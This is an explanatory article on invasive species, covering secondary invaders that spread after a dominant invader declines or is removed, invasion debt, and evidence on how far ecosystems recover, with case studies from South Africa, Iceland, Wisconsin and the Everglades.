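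Long-term records can help where such an experiment is impractical, but *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* points out that they can't confirm alternative stable states without experiments or models. Scheffer and colleagues consider the case strongest when ecologists have observed repeated shifts, studied the feedbacks that maintain each state, and shown with a model that those feedbacks could explain the field data.

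Managers can act on less evidence than this. If the restored plots are still in good condition after ten years and the neighbouring plots are not, a single round of planting may be worth paying for, whether the neighbouring plots are stuck in a degraded state or only recovering slowly.

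## Secondary invaders that fill the gap

When an invader declines or people remove it, other species can use the space, light and nutrients it leaves. A non-native species that increases when this happens is called a secondary invader. It may already have been present in small numbers or may arrive from nearby. If it does similar harm, the ecosystem stays degraded even after the first invader's effects have worn off.

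### Changes that resemble secondary invasion

Sometimes the first invader comes back, which is called reinvasion. At a nature reserve in Buffalo, New York, crews cut down European buckthorn, an invasive woody plant, in 2012 but did not return to treat it. By 2021 the buckthorn had regrown densely, according to Jacobs, Goodrich and Warren (2026), in *Invader removal restructures multitrophic communities and triggers secondary invasion*. The remedy for reinvasion is more thorough control of the same plant.

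Native plants can also take over, though they aren't invaders. C·I·B (2020), the news site of a South African research centre for invasion biology, describes "weedy native species dominance" as the spread of native species that are not typical of the area. These plants can take up space and hinder other seedlings.

In displacement, the newcomer causes the first invader's decline instead of benefiting from it. A displacing species must be spreading before the decline begins, so the order of events is a clue. A better test is to remove the newcomer from some plots. If the first invader recovers there, the newcomer was suppressing it.

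A newcomer may also increase by coincidence. In the Society Islands, for example, the New Guinea flatworm might have spread even if the rosy wolf snail had not declined.

Ecologists disagree about how broadly to define "secondary invader". O'Loughlin and Green (2017), in *Secondary invasion*, would reserve the term for species that could not have invaded without changes made by an earlier invader. Pearson, Ortega and colleagues (2018), in *Secondary invasion re‐redefined*, reply that such cases are rare, and that O'Loughlin and Green's review produced only two examples that might qualify. Most ecosystems are open to invasion, so the first invader is more likely to have kept the second scarce than to have made its arrival possible. The broader definition is more useful for studying population collapses, because the second invader can do harm whether or not it needed the first to invade.

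### What replaces a weed after control

Most of the evidence comes from weed control. *Secondary invasion* (Pearson, Ortega and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 168 studies of efforts to control invasive plants on land. Only 29% measured the rest of the plant community well enough to show whether other introduced plants had increased, so the others could have reported success without showing what replaced the weed.

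Pearson and colleagues combined 60 cases from 38 studies. Control usually reduced the target plant greatly. Pearson and Ortega (2016), in *The Ecology and Management of Plant Invasions*, reported that it did so in 96% of studies. But native plants increased only weakly, and the average effect on other introduced plants was twice as large. Of the secondary invaders the team identified, 89% were classified as noxious or invasive.

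An effect size puts results from different studies on a common scale, so an effect twice as large does not necessarily mean twice as many plants. The average also doesn't show how often secondary invasion happens. Researchers may be more likely to record the whole plant community at sites where other weeds are already a problem, which would make secondary invasion look more common than it is.

In some places, secondary invasion may not happen, or may do limited damage. *A Long-Term Experimental Case Study of the Ecological Effectiveness and Cost Effectiveness* reports on the control of bitou bush, an invasive shrub, in an Australian national park. At least three years after the last herbicide treatment, bitou bush had not returned significantly. Earlier work elsewhere had found that other invasive plants moved in after bitou bush was removed. The study suggests possible reasons for the difference,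 including past sand mining, grazing and which other invaders were nearby.

Native species can benefit from an invader's removal even when secondary invaders move in. In *Experimental removal of an invasive tree in Galápagos*, about 40% of the individuals of a threatened native tree established where researchers had removed the invader, compared with 5% where they had left it. Fast-growing secondary invaders and rats that ate seedlings still held the native tree back.

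### Release from the dominant invader

Pearson and colleagues conclude that other introduced species grow after the dominant plant is gone mainly because they are released from competition. The dominant plant had been suppressing them by taking most of the light, water and space. Such competition between invaders is called invasional interference, and *Clash of the Invaders* notes that it can limit the numbers and spread of both species.

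A simple model shows how release can favour another weed even where native plants are more common. Suppose that an invader covers 80% of a site, native plants cover 15% and a second weed covers 5%. When the invader disappears, both remaining groups spread into the open ground:

dn/dt = r₁nF

dw/dt = r₂wF

Here n and w are the shares of the site covered by natives and by the weed, F is the share that is open, and r₁ and r₂ are their growth rates. If the weed grows three times as fast, then by the time natives have multiplied by some factor k, the weed has multiplied by k³. The site is full again when

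0.15k + 0.05k³ = 1

which gives a k of about 2.35. Natives end up with 35% of the site and the weed with 65%, although natives began with three times as much ground.

If control removes only half of the invader, the weed rises to about 32% instead of 65%. The model therefore predicts that secondary invaders will increase more where control is more successful, and Pearson and colleagues found this correlation. They also found that neither the control method nor the target's growth form, such as tree or grass, explained how much secondary invaders increased. If herbicide damage or digging were the main cause, the increase should have differed between control methods.

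This is reasonable evidence for release, but the same correlation would appear if thorough treatment did more damage to the surrounding plants, or if the densest infestations left the strongest legacies in the soil. Sixty cases divided among several methods may also be too few to detect a real difference between the methods.

Release from competition also doesn't explain why introduced plants gained more than natives, since both had lost the same competitor. The model produces this result only under the assumption that the weed grows faster. Pearson and colleagues acknowledge that side effects of treatment, soil legacies, changing environmental conditions and differences between native and introduced plants may contribute. In most cases, release probably allows other plants to spread, and these factors help determine which species do.

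### Seed, soil and side effects

Natives may lose partly because too few of their seeds are present when the ground opens, as in the Scottish oak woods after rhododendron. In the model, sowing enough natives to double their share to 30% immediately after the invader disappears would leave natives with 60% of the site and the weed with 40%. Field evidence also suggests that an early start matters. *Meta-analysis identifies native priority as a mechanism*, which combines restoration experiments that used seed, reports that establishing natives first can reduce the performance of invasive plants by more than 50%.

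Altered soil can also favour one successor over another. *Soil and litter legacy effects of pine invasion on subsequent reinvasion* describes an experiment in which researchers in New Zealand collected soil and litter from uninvaded grassland and from lodgepole pine stands that managers had killed with herbicide two years earlier. They added this material, live or sterilised, to pots of sterile soil and grew three introduced conifers. The invasion's legacy harmed lodgepole pine itself, was neutral for Douglas fir and benefited radiata pine.

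Soil microbes were mainly responsible. The physical presence of litter helped seedlings establish, but the microbes in it hindered them. Release from competition can't explain the differences between the species, since the pots contained no mature lodgepole pines. In this case secondary invasion could be a legacy effect, in which changes caused by the first invader favour its successor.

New Zealand foresters plant radiata pine and Douglas fir more than any other introduced conifers, so seed from plantations could reach many cleared sites. But the experiment covered only seedling establishment and early growth. It also compared introduced conifers only with each other, so it doesn't show whether the altered soil would help radiata pine compete with native plants. Planting natives and radiata pine together on cleared and uninvaded ground would test this.

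Side effects of treatment are hardest to rule out in Tekiela and Barney's stiltgrass experiment in Virginia, because the weeding disturbed the plots. The cleared plots had as many native species as the uninvaded plots, but as many invasive species as the plots still full of stiltgrass. Tekiela and Barney name ladysthumb and clearweed among the new weeds. Clearweed is native to eastern North America, so of the two only ladysthumb is a secondary invader.

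The weeding had to continue every summer because the plots were inside a larger invasion and stiltgrass seedlings kept appearing. Tekiela and Barney expect stiltgrass to return if the weeding stops, which could leave the forest floor with both the first invader and the weeds that followed it.

### Clearing in South Africa

South Africa has cleared invasive plants from many landscapes, and specialists often see other introduced plants or weedy natives spread afterwards. But a review described by C·I·B found only 27 studies of secondary invasion in the country and eight of weedy native dominance. It concluded that researchers seldom report either outcome and often fail to name or define it correctly.

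Policy may contribute to the problem. South African rules focus on the target species and offer no clear incentive to deal with a successor that is not already listed as a target. A clearing programme can therefore meet its objective while another invader takes over the same land.

Lasting changes left by the first invader probably help secondary invaders at some of these sites. In the fynbos, for example, soil nitrate stayed high for ten years after acacias were cleared, which should help fast-growing weeds. But a weed that grows there may also have benefited from the light and space that clearing opened up. Raising nitrate on uninvaded plots, with and without openings in the native vegetation, would help to separate these effects.

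### Animals as secondary invaders

Removing a plant can benefit an invasive animal. In 2021, Jacobs and colleagues compared 18 plots at the Buffalo reserve, six of which crews had cleared of buckthorn in 2020 and then treated with herbicide. Clearing was associated with a tenfold increase in non-woody plant cover and species number, but the cleared plots also had three to five times as many European fire ants, an invasive species that preys on native insects.

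Jacobs and colleagues had expected fewer ants in the cleared plots, because the species prefers moist shade. But ants were most numerous where leaf litter was thick, and the cleared plots had more litter. Plots with more ants also tended to have fewer bees. This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from a single site where five of the six untreated plots were close together, so the cleared and untreated areas might have differed before the clearing. A survey of ants before and after clearing would be more convincing.

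Removing one invasive animal can let another increase. On an island with introduced cats and rats, for example, killing the cats may let the rats multiply and eat more native birds' eggs. When a smaller predator increases because a larger one has disappeared, ecologists call it mesopredator release. Removing an invasive prey species can also do harm, at least for a time, if the predator that ate it switches to native prey.

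*Potential problems of removing one invasive species at a time* (Ballari, 2016) combined 128 observations from eight studies of invasive vertebrates. Each study compared native species living with two invaders to those living with only one. The average effect of removing one invader was negative or neutral in every category.

Most of the effects were small. Ballari measured them with Hedges' d, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the typical variation within each group. When the removed species was a carnivore, d was −0.13, so natives did worse by about an eighth of a standard deviation. For omnivores, d was −0.32, but this was based on four observations.

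These results don't show that eradicating a single invader usually backfires. About 83% of the observations involved two carnivores, and only 15% came from islands, where many eradications take place. Several of the studies tested how young fish or tadpoles fed, grew or competed, so the remaining invader may have had no chance to multiply. They are better evidence that invaders interfere with each other than that one replaces another. *Interactions among multiple invasive animals* also found that invaders reduced each other's performance on average, although the most common result in individual studies was no effect. Ballari expects that removing one invader helps native species in some situations the eight studies did not cover.

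### Lupin and cow parsley in Iceland

Nootka lupin, an invasive North American plant that adds nitrogen to the soil, has declined at some sites in Iceland without human control. People introduced it to restore eroded land. For *Langtímaáhrif alaskalúpínu á gróður og jarðveg á Íslandi* (2018), Magnússon, Magnússon and Sigurðsson returned to 15 sites about 20 years after first surveying them and found 69 of their original 93 plots.

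Lupin usually reached its greatest cover within 10 to 15 years. At a few southern sites it thinned out or disappeared within 25 to 45 years of arriving, leaving grassland with abundant moss and flowering plants. Magnússon and colleagues think the moss and grass prevented lupin seedlings from establishing, so each patch died out as its older plants did. No other dominant invader replaced the lupin, but the grassland differed from the earlier vegetation, since much of that ground had been almost bare.

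The outcome was different on Hrísey, an island off the north coast. Cow parsley, another introduced plant, spread over old lupin stands and smothered both the lupin and most of the plants growing with it. In the northern plots that the team could resurvey, lupin disappeared within 45 years only where cow parsley had overrun it. Cow parsley therefore seems to have caused at least part of the decline, which makes this a case of displacement.

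Strayer and colleagues describe how lupin can raise soil nitrogen, which cow parsley needs, and so help cow parsley replace it. Lupin can enrich poor soil. At the southern sites, nitrogen in the top 10 centimetres increased by about 60 kilograms per hectare each year, which would add up to 1.8 tonnes per hectare over 30 years.

Hrísey is weaker evidence for this explanation. The lupin there had spread over heathland, and Magnússon and colleagues found no significant rise in total nitrogen on northern heathland, where the soil was already fairly rich. Lupin might still have made more of the nitrogen available to plants without measurably changing the total. Researchers could find out how much cow parsley depends on lupin by sowing it in lupin stands and in nearby heath that lupin never reached, with existing plants cleared from some plots in each.

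### Zebra and quagga mussels

The replacement of zebra mussels by quagga mussels is a clearer case of displacement. Zebra mussels spread more readily and often reach a lake first, but the closely related quagga mussel is usually the stronger competitor. Strayer and colleagues report that zebra mussels commonly boom and then collapse within a few years of the quagga mussels' arrival.

In much of the Great Lakes, the replacement of zebra mussels by quagga mussels greatly increased the total number of mussels and their effects on the rest of the ecosystem. A survey that counted only zebra mussels would have shown a collapse while the overall problem was getting worse. Combining the counts of both species would avoid this mistake, although the effect per mussel may differ between them.

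Strayer and colleagues suggest that similar sequences could be common. If species that spread quickly tend to be weaker competitors, the first invaders at a site will often give way to slower-spreading but stronger competitors. In places that receive many introduced species, some natural busts may therefore indicate that a stronger competitor has arrived. How often this happens is uncertain, because the trade-off between spreading and competing may not hold for most invaders.

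### From removals to natural busts

Clearing opens a large area in days or weeks, whereas a natural decline may take decades. In the model above, a slower decline does not favour native plants, because natives and the second weed both grow in proportion to the open ground, and opening it gradually slows both equally. The final split is 35% to 65% whether the invader dies overnight or over 30 years.

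The speed matters only if it changes something else, such as how much damage the treatment does or how well each species grows in partial shade:

| Situation | Natives' final share | Second weed's final share |
|---|---|---|
| Invader disappears at any speed, with no other effects | 35% | 65% |
| Sudden clearing also kills half of the natives | 19% | 81% |
| Slow decline leaves enough shade that natives grow as fast as the weed | 75% | 25% |

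A natural bust avoids the damage in the second row, so it will probably lead to somewhat less secondary invasion than clearing does. The third row would apply to some native forest plants, but a shade-tolerant weed could gain the advantage instead. A slow decline also gives seed more time to arrive, which helps natives only if they still grow nearby.

Experiments have tested only a small part of the range of speeds at which invasive populations die off. In *Influence of Invasive Tree Kill Rates on Native and Invasive Plant Establishment*, Loh and Daehler (2007) compared methods of killing an introduced tree in Hawaii. The slowest took 20 months, whereas lupin in southern Iceland took decades to decline.

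Biological control, in which people release a natural enemy of the invader, is probably a closer comparison than clearing because nobody cuts, sprays or digs. *Modeling Top-Down and Bottom-Up Drivers of a Regime Shift* documents multiple South African sites where submerged invasive plants became dominant after biological control suppressed floating ones. Side effects of clearing can't explain these cases. The shift probably depends on nutrient pollution as well as the suppression of floating plants, since tank experiments supported both as causes.

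How often such replacements occur is unknown. *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?* lists only a few cases in which one weed replaced another after biological control, and attributes this to a lack of data. Some warnings are forecasts rather than observations. For example, WSSA's *Secondary Weed Infestations Possible After Successful Control of Tamarisk* advises managers to prepare for Russian knapweed and downy brome if either grows near dying tamarisk, an invasive shrub.

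Natural declines have also had mixed results. When molasses grass weakened in Hawaii, the later conditions favoured an introduced tree that birds were already spreading, while some of Iceland's lupin gave way to grassland. Removal studies therefore give good reason to watch for secondary invaders after a natural bust, but they can't be used to predict how often one will take over. A more direct test would be to cut some patches of lupin in southern Iceland as they begin to thin, leave neighbouring patches to fade, and compare the vegetation 20 years later.

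## Invasion debt and surviving remnants

Secondary invaders benefit from another species' decline, but many future invasions don't depend on such a decline. They involve species that people have already planted or accidentally imported but that have yet to spread. Ecologists use the term invasion debt for the future introductions, establishments, spread and harm that past actions have set in motion.

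Essl, Dullinger and colleagues (2011), in *Socioeconomic legacy yields an invasion debt*, used "invasion debt" for the possibility that a country's alien species reflect what people did decades ago more than what they do now. They tested this on ten groups of organisms, including plants, fungi, fish and insects, in 28 European countries. Their indicators of economic activity were population density, income per person and the share of exports in the economy, according to the University of Vienna's *Globalisation burdens future generations with biological invasions*. The 1900 values explained present numbers of established alien species better than the 2000 values did.

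The link with recent activity was stronger for birds and insects, which disperse well. This fits the idea of a delay, which should be shorter for species that spread quickly. But most of the introductions took place after 1950, so a delay in spreading since 1900 can't explain them. Early trade may have created routes and gardens that brought in more species later, or the 1900 figures may reflect some lasting difference between countries.

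A newer study has the same ambiguity. Canelles, Pérez-Granados and colleagues (2025), in *Policies slow biological invasions in Europe, but legacies still matter*, examined land species that had spread between countries in the European Union and the United Kingdom. The number established before 1995 was the strongest predictor of how many established afterwards. Countries with more policies against invasions gained fewer new species than their history would suggest. Canelles and colleagues think the conditions that caused the earlier invasions persist. If so, part of the pattern comes from continuing exposure and would end if the exposure did, whereas a true backlog would keep producing invaders for decades.

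### The four parts of the debt

In *Invasion debt*, Rouget, Robertson and colleagues (2016) divided the debt into four parts and estimated three of them for Australian acacias in South Africa. They call a species invasive once it reproduces and spreads at multiple sites, even if no one has shown that it does harm.

| Part | What it counts | Estimate for acacias over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction debt | Species that people will bring in | Not estimated |
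| Establishment debt | Introduced species that will become invasive | 4, in addition to 14 already invasive |
| Spread debt | Extra area that invaders will occupy | 62,260 km² |
| Impact debt | Extra harm or cost | US$593.6 million |

The introduction debt is the expected number of new arrivals over T years:

D = Σ [1 − (1 − p)^T]

Here p is the chance that a particular species arrives in a given year, and the sum covers every species that could arrive. If 200 species each have a 1% chance a year, about 36 will arrive within 20 years. Border controls that halved the annual chance would reduce this to about 19. This part is the least like a debt, because it depends on trade that has not happened yet.

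For the establishment debt, the team gave each introduced acacia a probability of becoming invasive. A species with too little suitable climate scored zero. The others started at 1, and the team halved a species' score if people did not plant it on a large scale, again if it was not invasive elsewhere, and again if it had arrived after 1877. The lowest possible score for a species with enough suitable climate was 0.125, so eight species with that score would together add one expected invader. The scores are reasonable guesses, but the team did not derive them from observed rates of invasion.

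The spread debt depends heavily on the assumption that the area each species covers grows by 10% a year wherever the climate suits it. At that rate, an area grows to 6.7 times its original size in 20 years. At 5% a year, it would grow to only 2.7 times its original size, and the spread debt would be about 70% smaller.

Rouget and colleagues then multiplied the extra area by US$9,535, the cost of clearing a square kilometre. The resulting impact debt covers only the cost of removing the trees, not the water they use or the native species they displace, and it assumes that costs rise in proportion to area. *Projecting future damage costs of non-native species*, a study of five introduced mammals in Japan, instead found that damage costs for three of them, including the small Indian mongoose, stayed minimal until the population passed a threshold density, then rose steeply. Low costs for such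 a species are therefore poor evidence that costs will stay low.

*The global geography of plant invasion risk* covers 9,701 plant species that have established outside their native ranges. About 34% of the world's land is suitable for at least a tenth of them. The study projects that this share will rise to about 37% or 38% by the end of the century, and that the most suitable areas will shift towards regions that are now cooler. Many of the species may never reach all the land where they could grow, so these figures are closer to an upper limit on the spread debt than to a forecast.

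### Why one collapse leaves most of the debt

The collapse of one invader reduces the invasion debt, meaning the gains still to come among invaders, only by that species' share. It may also eliminate much of the extinction debt, meaning the losses still to come among native species, if that invader was the main threat to them.

The costliest acacia species is estimated to account for up to US$174 million of the impact debt. If it vanished tomorrow and left no seeds, about 71% of the projected clearing cost would remain. That remainder covers only the other acacias, while South Africa has over 3,500 alien species living outside captivity or cultivation, according to the South African National Biodiversity Institute's *A4. The prevention and management of biological invasions remain a priority*. Trees in plantations and gardens would keep producing seed, and some of the other invaders might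 spread faster into the space the lost species had occupied.

Trade routes also continue after an invader collapses. Ricciardi and MacIsaac (2022) report in *Vector control reduces the rate of species invasion* that ecologists attribute 65% of invasions in the Great Lakes–St Lawrence basin since 1959 to ballast water, which ships carry for stability and discharge in port. A collapse of zebra mussels in one of those lakes would not change what arriving ships carried.

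### When the predicted invasions do not come

Invasion debts are less fixed and less certain than the word "debt" suggests. Rouget and colleagues say that a debt can shrink as well as grow, and the glossary entry *invasion debts* from IPBES, the intergovernmental biodiversity body, refers to a potential increase "in the absence of any interventions".

Intervention can sharply reduce new invasions, as it did in the Great Lakes. Rules introduced in 1993 required ships to exchange their ballast water in mid-ocean, but they did not cover every ship and failed to stop the invasions. Canada in 2006 and the United States in 2008 began requiring all transoceanic ships to flush their tanks with seawater. Over three 13-year periods, researchers detected 19 new non-native species in 1981–1993, 26 in 1994–2006 and 4 in 2007–2019, according to The Conversation's *Ballast water management is reducing the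 flow of invasive species*. A projection based on the middle period would have overestimated the last count by 22. A few more species may be present but undetected, though probably not enough to explain so large a drop.

Other predicted invasions fail without any intervention. For *Even well-studied groups of alien species might be poorly inventoried* (2018), Magona, Richardson and colleagues searched herbariums, old publications and planting sites for Australian acacias in South Africa. They found evidence of 141 introduced species, about twice the previous estimate, but could confirm only 33 as still present. Of those, 15 were invasive, five had established but were not yet invasive, and 13 showed no sign of producing offspring that could themselves reproduce. EPPO, a European plant protection organisation, notes that many of the missing species came from old forestry trials and never established,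 and that some sites may have had the wrong climate.

Rouget and colleagues estimated a considerable spread debt for *Acacia acinacea*, but Magona and colleagues could not confirm that any survived in the country. If it has died out there, that debt never existed. Potential invaders can also be overlooked. *Acacia stricta* was missing from a standard review of the country's forestry acacias and has since become invasive. The forecast might therefore be roughly right about the number of new invaders but wrong about which species they are.

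The overall rate of spread may also have been slower than predicted. SANBI reports that the cover of selected invasive plants in South Africa rose by 10.6% between 2008 and 2023, or about 0.7% a year, far below the 10% a year that Rouget and colleagues assumed. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the survey included other plants, measured cover differently and took place while crews were clearing many of the invaders. Still, the survey suggests that exponential growth at 10% a year is a poor prediction of spread in a country that manages its invaders.

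The missing acacia invasions may only be late. *Invading plants remain undetected in a lag phase* (2024), which analysed records of 3,505 plant species, warns that a species' present state is a poor predictor of its future spread. But, as with extinction debt, the estimate is hard to test if missing invasions can be explained as late. A forecast with a deadline avoids this problem. Rouget and colleagues used distribution records from 2011, so a survey in about 2031 could check whether four more acacias had become invasive.

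An invasion debt can shrink because invasions have sped up. Suppose people introduce ten future invaders a year, and each takes 50 years to start spreading. At any time, about 500 have yet to spread. If trade doubles introductions to 20 a year but more frequent planting shortens the delay to 20 years, only 400 have yet to spread, although twice as many invasions will eventually begin each year. *Time lags and the invasion debt in plant naturalisations* (2021) makes this argument and finds that dates of introduction and establishment in Britain support the prediction that delays have shortened.

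### What the collapsed invader leaves behind

The species that collapsed may also return from seeds in the soil, from patches that escaped the collapse, or from a sparse population across its old range.

An invasive plant can persist as seed in the soil after all the standing plants have died. Many Australian acacias have hard-coated seeds that can survive in soil for decades, and the heat of a fire prompts many of them to germinate. Suppose an acacia stand leaves 1,000 live seeds per square metre, and 20% of those remaining die or germinate each year. After 20 years, about 12 seeds per square metre would remain, or about 115,000 per hectare. Even if no seedling ever matured, it would take about 72 years for the number to fall below one per hectare. If a few seedlings matured and shed seed, much of this decline would have to happen again. For most of this time, a survey of living trees would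 find no acacias, but one fire could produce a dense new stand.

Unaffected patches matter most when the cause of the collapse was local. A disease might kill nearly all the invasive fish in a lake but miss those in a pond upstream. Once the disease has died out in the lake, a flood could carry healthy fish down from the pond. If the disease persisted in the lake, those fish would probably fail to re-establish the population.

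A sleeper population is a non-native population that persists at low numbers but could surge if conditions change. It may have been scarce since it arrived or become scarce after a boom. Flood and colleagues report 17 non-native and 39 native fish species in the fresh waters of Everglades National Park, and most of the non-native species are scarce. The African jewelfish was also scarce there until its density rose 25-fold in a single year.

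If a population stays small for years, something must be limiting its growth, perhaps a predator, a shortage of food, cold winters or competition from another invader. If that limit weakens, the population can recover quickly, because recovery time depends on how many times it has to double. A population that has fallen by 90% needs about 3.3 doublings to return to its peak, and one that has fallen by 99.9% needs only about ten.

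In South Africa's Limpopo catchment, cover of the shrub *Chromolaena odorata* fell by about 98% between aerial surveys that ended in 2008 and 2023, from the equivalent of 1,336 hectares of solid canopy to 32, according to *Changes in the cover of selected invasive alien plant taxa*. The remnant would need fewer than six doublings to regain its earlier cover, which would take about 11 years if it doubled every two years.

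Small populations don't always recover, because the last few animals may fail to find mates and a single drought may kill an isolated patch of plants. Most scarce non-native species may never surge. Species that have boomed before at the same site deserve closer attention than those that have always been rare, since the boom showed that the site could support large numbers.

Finding the survivors is difficult. In the Everglades, Flood and colleagues usually took 21 samples at each site on each visit, using a trap that encloses one square metre. If an invasive fish survived at a density of one per 100 square metres (10,000 per square kilometre), scattered at random, a visit would miss it about 81% of the time. Five visits, a full year's sampling, would still miss it about 35% of the time.

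Sun, Everts and colleagues add in *Dark invasions as cryptic components of biological invasions* that survivors may be on private land or in hard-to-reach places, and that official lists of harmful species influence where managers look. Attention may also fade after a bust, when money moves to more obvious problems.

Testing water for traces of DNA can detect fish that conventional capture methods miss. Sun and colleagues cite surveys that detected Asian carp this way in waterways around Chicago. But water can carry DNA downstream, and some of it may come from dead fish, so a positive sample justifies searching harder but doesn't prove that a living population is there.

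## How far ecosystems recover

If the surviving invaders stay scarce, the ecosystem has a chance to recover. To judge whether it has recovered, ecologists must specify what should recover, what they are comparing it with and how much time has passed.

The most direct evidence comes from invaders that declined without a control campaign, because the side effects of removal can't have influenced the result.

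### Rusty crayfish in Wisconsin

Rusty crayfish have little effect on plants or snails when traps catch fewer than five males each, so Szydlowski and colleagues used that threshold to group their ten Wisconsin lakes. Three lakes were below it on more than 85% of sampling occasions from 1987 to 2020, and three were above it. Two others went through a complete boom and bust during that period, with few crayfish in 1987, many in 2002 and 2011, and few again in 2020. In the remaining two, crayfish declined from their highest recorded level in 1987, so the plant and snail surveys began at the peak.

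The table shows how the four lakes with declines compared with the low-crayfish and high-crayfish lakes. Abundance and species richness gave the same picture.

| Lakes | Group | 1987 | 2002 and 2011 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full boom and bust on record | Plants | Like low-crayfish lakes | Like high-crayfish lakes | Like low-crayfish lakes |
| Full boom and bust on record | Snails | Like low-crayfish lakes | Like high-crayfish lakes | In between |
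| Surveys began at the peak | Plants | Like high-crayfish lakes | Like high-crayfish lakes | In between |
| Surveys began at the peak | Snails | Worse than high-crayfish lakes | Like high-crayfish lakes | In between |

In lakes where surveys covered the crayfish population's full boom and bust, plants recovered from heavy damage to the level found with few crayfish in the nine years between the last two surveys. The mix of species also moved back towards its earlier state. In Plum Lake, the two most abundant plants in 2020 were the same as in 1987, but in Little John Lake, a milfoil that had been the fourth most common plant in 1987 was still missing. Crayfish do more damage to plants with delicate or branching stems, such as milfoils, than to plants that grow as a rosette of leaves.

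"Like low-crayfish lakes" here means a statistical test found no significant difference. With only two lakes in each declining group, the test could have missed a moderate shortfall. The rise between 2011 and 2020 is better evidence of recovery than the match with the reference lakes.

Snails probably couldn't recover until the plants had, even though they move around more easily, because they need plants for shelter from fish and for the film of algae that grows on leaves. Earlier work in the region fits this. When researchers trapped crayfish out of a small lake, the plants came back substantially but the bottom-dwelling invertebrates did not, perhaps because fish had also recovered and were eating them.

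Snails also became scarcer in the low-crayfish lakes, which complicates their use as a reference. The later surveys took place two or three weeks further into the summer, and many of these snails die after breeding. About 75% of the snails collected in 1987 were alive, compared with only 43% in 2020. A falling reference can make a damaged lake appear to recover. If a lake holds steady at 40 snails per square metre while its reference falls from 100 to 50, it goes from 40% to 80% of the reference. Snails in the recovering lakes still fell short of the lower reference, so the shortfall is probably real.

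### Depleted seed banks and the plants that returned anyway

Some researchers had expected the plants to recover less. Baldridge and Lodge (2012), in *Short and long-term impacts and recovery potential*, had examined how plants and snails might recover in lakes damaged by rusty crayfish. In 2014 they reported that the sediment of invaded lakes held fewer live seeds than that of uninvaded lakes, and concluded that plants had only modest potential to regrow from those seeds. This implied that managers might have to replant.

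Szydlowski and colleagues say that the strong recovery of plants refutes this. Many plants in these lakes spread mainly by vegetative growth, in which a new plant develops from part of an old one, so a few survivors can recolonise a lake bed with hardly any seed. Seeds may still have helped, since slender naiad, which readily produces them, recovered in both lakes where a full boom and bust was recorded.

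The refutation is convincing for those two lakes but less so for the other two, where plants were still below the low-crayfish level in 2020 even though crayfish had been declining for up to 33 years. A seed shortage could be part of the reason. Sowing native plants in a few bays of each lake would test this and cost much less than replanting a whole lake.

Even a full recovery would not make up for what people lost in the meantime. Szydlowski and colleagues cite an estimate that the invasion cost Vilas County, where the ten lakes are, $1.5 million a year in lost fishing during its first 30 years, or about $45 million in total. The recovery also may not last, because the returning plants could shelter crayfish from fish and allow another boom.

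### Two verdicts on the Everglades

Two research teams reached apparently opposite conclusions about what followed the African jewelfish boom in Everglades National Park. By 2016, shortly before their collapse, jewelfish made up a quarter to half of total fish weight.

Pintar, Dorn and colleagues (2023), in *Contrasting invasion histories and effects of three non-native fishes*, used records from before the boom to build a model that predicted the number of each small native species from the season and water conditions. They compared these predictions with actual catches. During the boom, eastern mosquitofish, usually the most abundant fish in the marsh, were up to 50% scarcer than predicted. After the bust, the numbers of the worst-affected species roughly matched the predictions again. By contrast, Flood and colleagues found the lasting community change described earlier.

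Part of the explanation is the difference noted earlier between a species' numbers and its share of the community. Suppose a patch of marsh has ten mosquitofish, five killifish and one sunfish. The boom halves the mosquitofish and killifish, and both later return to their old numbers, but sunfish increase to five and stay there. Both harmed species have recovered completely, yet mosquitofish have gone from 63% of the community to 50%.

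The teams also measured recovery against different baselines. Pintar and colleagues thought the least killifish was among the species that had recovered, but Flood and colleagues found that its density did not rise after the bust at the two sites with the longest records. A species can match the model's prediction and still be below its old average if the model predicts low numbers for the current water conditions. Flood and colleagues also adjusted for water conditions, but only for the time since the marsh last dried out.

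A third difference is timing. Pintar and colleagues based their finding of recovery mainly on 2018 and 2019. The Asian swamp eel, another invasive predator, appeared at the study sites in the same part of the park in December 2019 and by 2021 had spread to all the sites surveyed for large fish. Flood and colleagues treated 2018 to 2021 as a single period, so eels may have caused some of the lasting change they attribute to the jewelfish boom, though probably not all of it. In Taylor Slough, a neighbouring part of the park that the eels had reached earlier, least killifish became more abundant as eels increased, so eels are a poor explanation for the killifish's continued scarcity. Analysing 2018 and 2019 separately would help, although two years of samples might be enough to detect only a large change.

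Invasive Asian swamp eels could undo whatever recovery there was. In Taylor Slough, two species of crayfish and two small fishes declined by 90% to 100% after the eels arrived. The eels can survive in the mud when the marsh dries out, so they are present when the water returns, a time when small animals used to breed with few predators around. Dorn and Pintar (2025), in *Predation by invasive Asian Swamp Eels collapsing aquatic communities*, warn that the eels threaten the food of wading birds, which a multibillion-dollar restoration programme aims to increase.

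Jewelfish may also have caused less of the original decline than the timing suggests. Pintar and colleagues checked a marsh to the north where jewelfish were rare or absent during the boom. Mosquitofish, flagfish and sailfin mollies became scarcer there in the same years. The effect was about a fifth as large as in the invaded marsh for mosquitofish, but about 60% as large for flagfish. Something other than jewelfish, perhaps water conditions, probably caused much of the flagfish decline, so the later rebound in flagfish is weak evidence of recovery from an invasion.

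A jewelfish collapse in a Florida lake calls for even more caution as evidence of recovery. *Collapse of a reproducing population of non-native African jewelfish* describes how low water left the fish with almost nowhere to hide. Jewelfish declined, but so did native mosquitofish and young bluegill, which rebounded when the water rose. The change in water level can explain both the native fish's decline and their return, whether or not jewelfish had ever harmed them.

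### Toads, hogweed and mudsnails

Cane toads, which people introduced to Australia, are poisonous to many of the animals that eat them. Brown and Shine (2019), in *Using a natural population collapse of an invasive species*, found that none of the 19 native species they counted at a site in the Australian tropics increased in number while the toad population fell by 98% over 27 months.

Brown and Shine argue that toads do most of their harm soon after they arrive, by rapidly wiping out top predators. After that, a fall in toad numbers makes little immediate difference. The remaining toads could also hold back any predators that return, because a single toad can be enough to kill one. A large lizard that used to come across a toad every week would still come across about one a year after a 98% decline. Brown and Shine therefore think that culling toads in areas they already occupy will help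 less than keeping them out of new areas, or teaching predators to avoid toads before the toads arrive.

Twenty-seven months is too short to show that the damage is permanent, because large predators breed slowly and may first have to return from elsewhere. The study tested whether toad control brings quick benefits, and it is good evidence that it does not.

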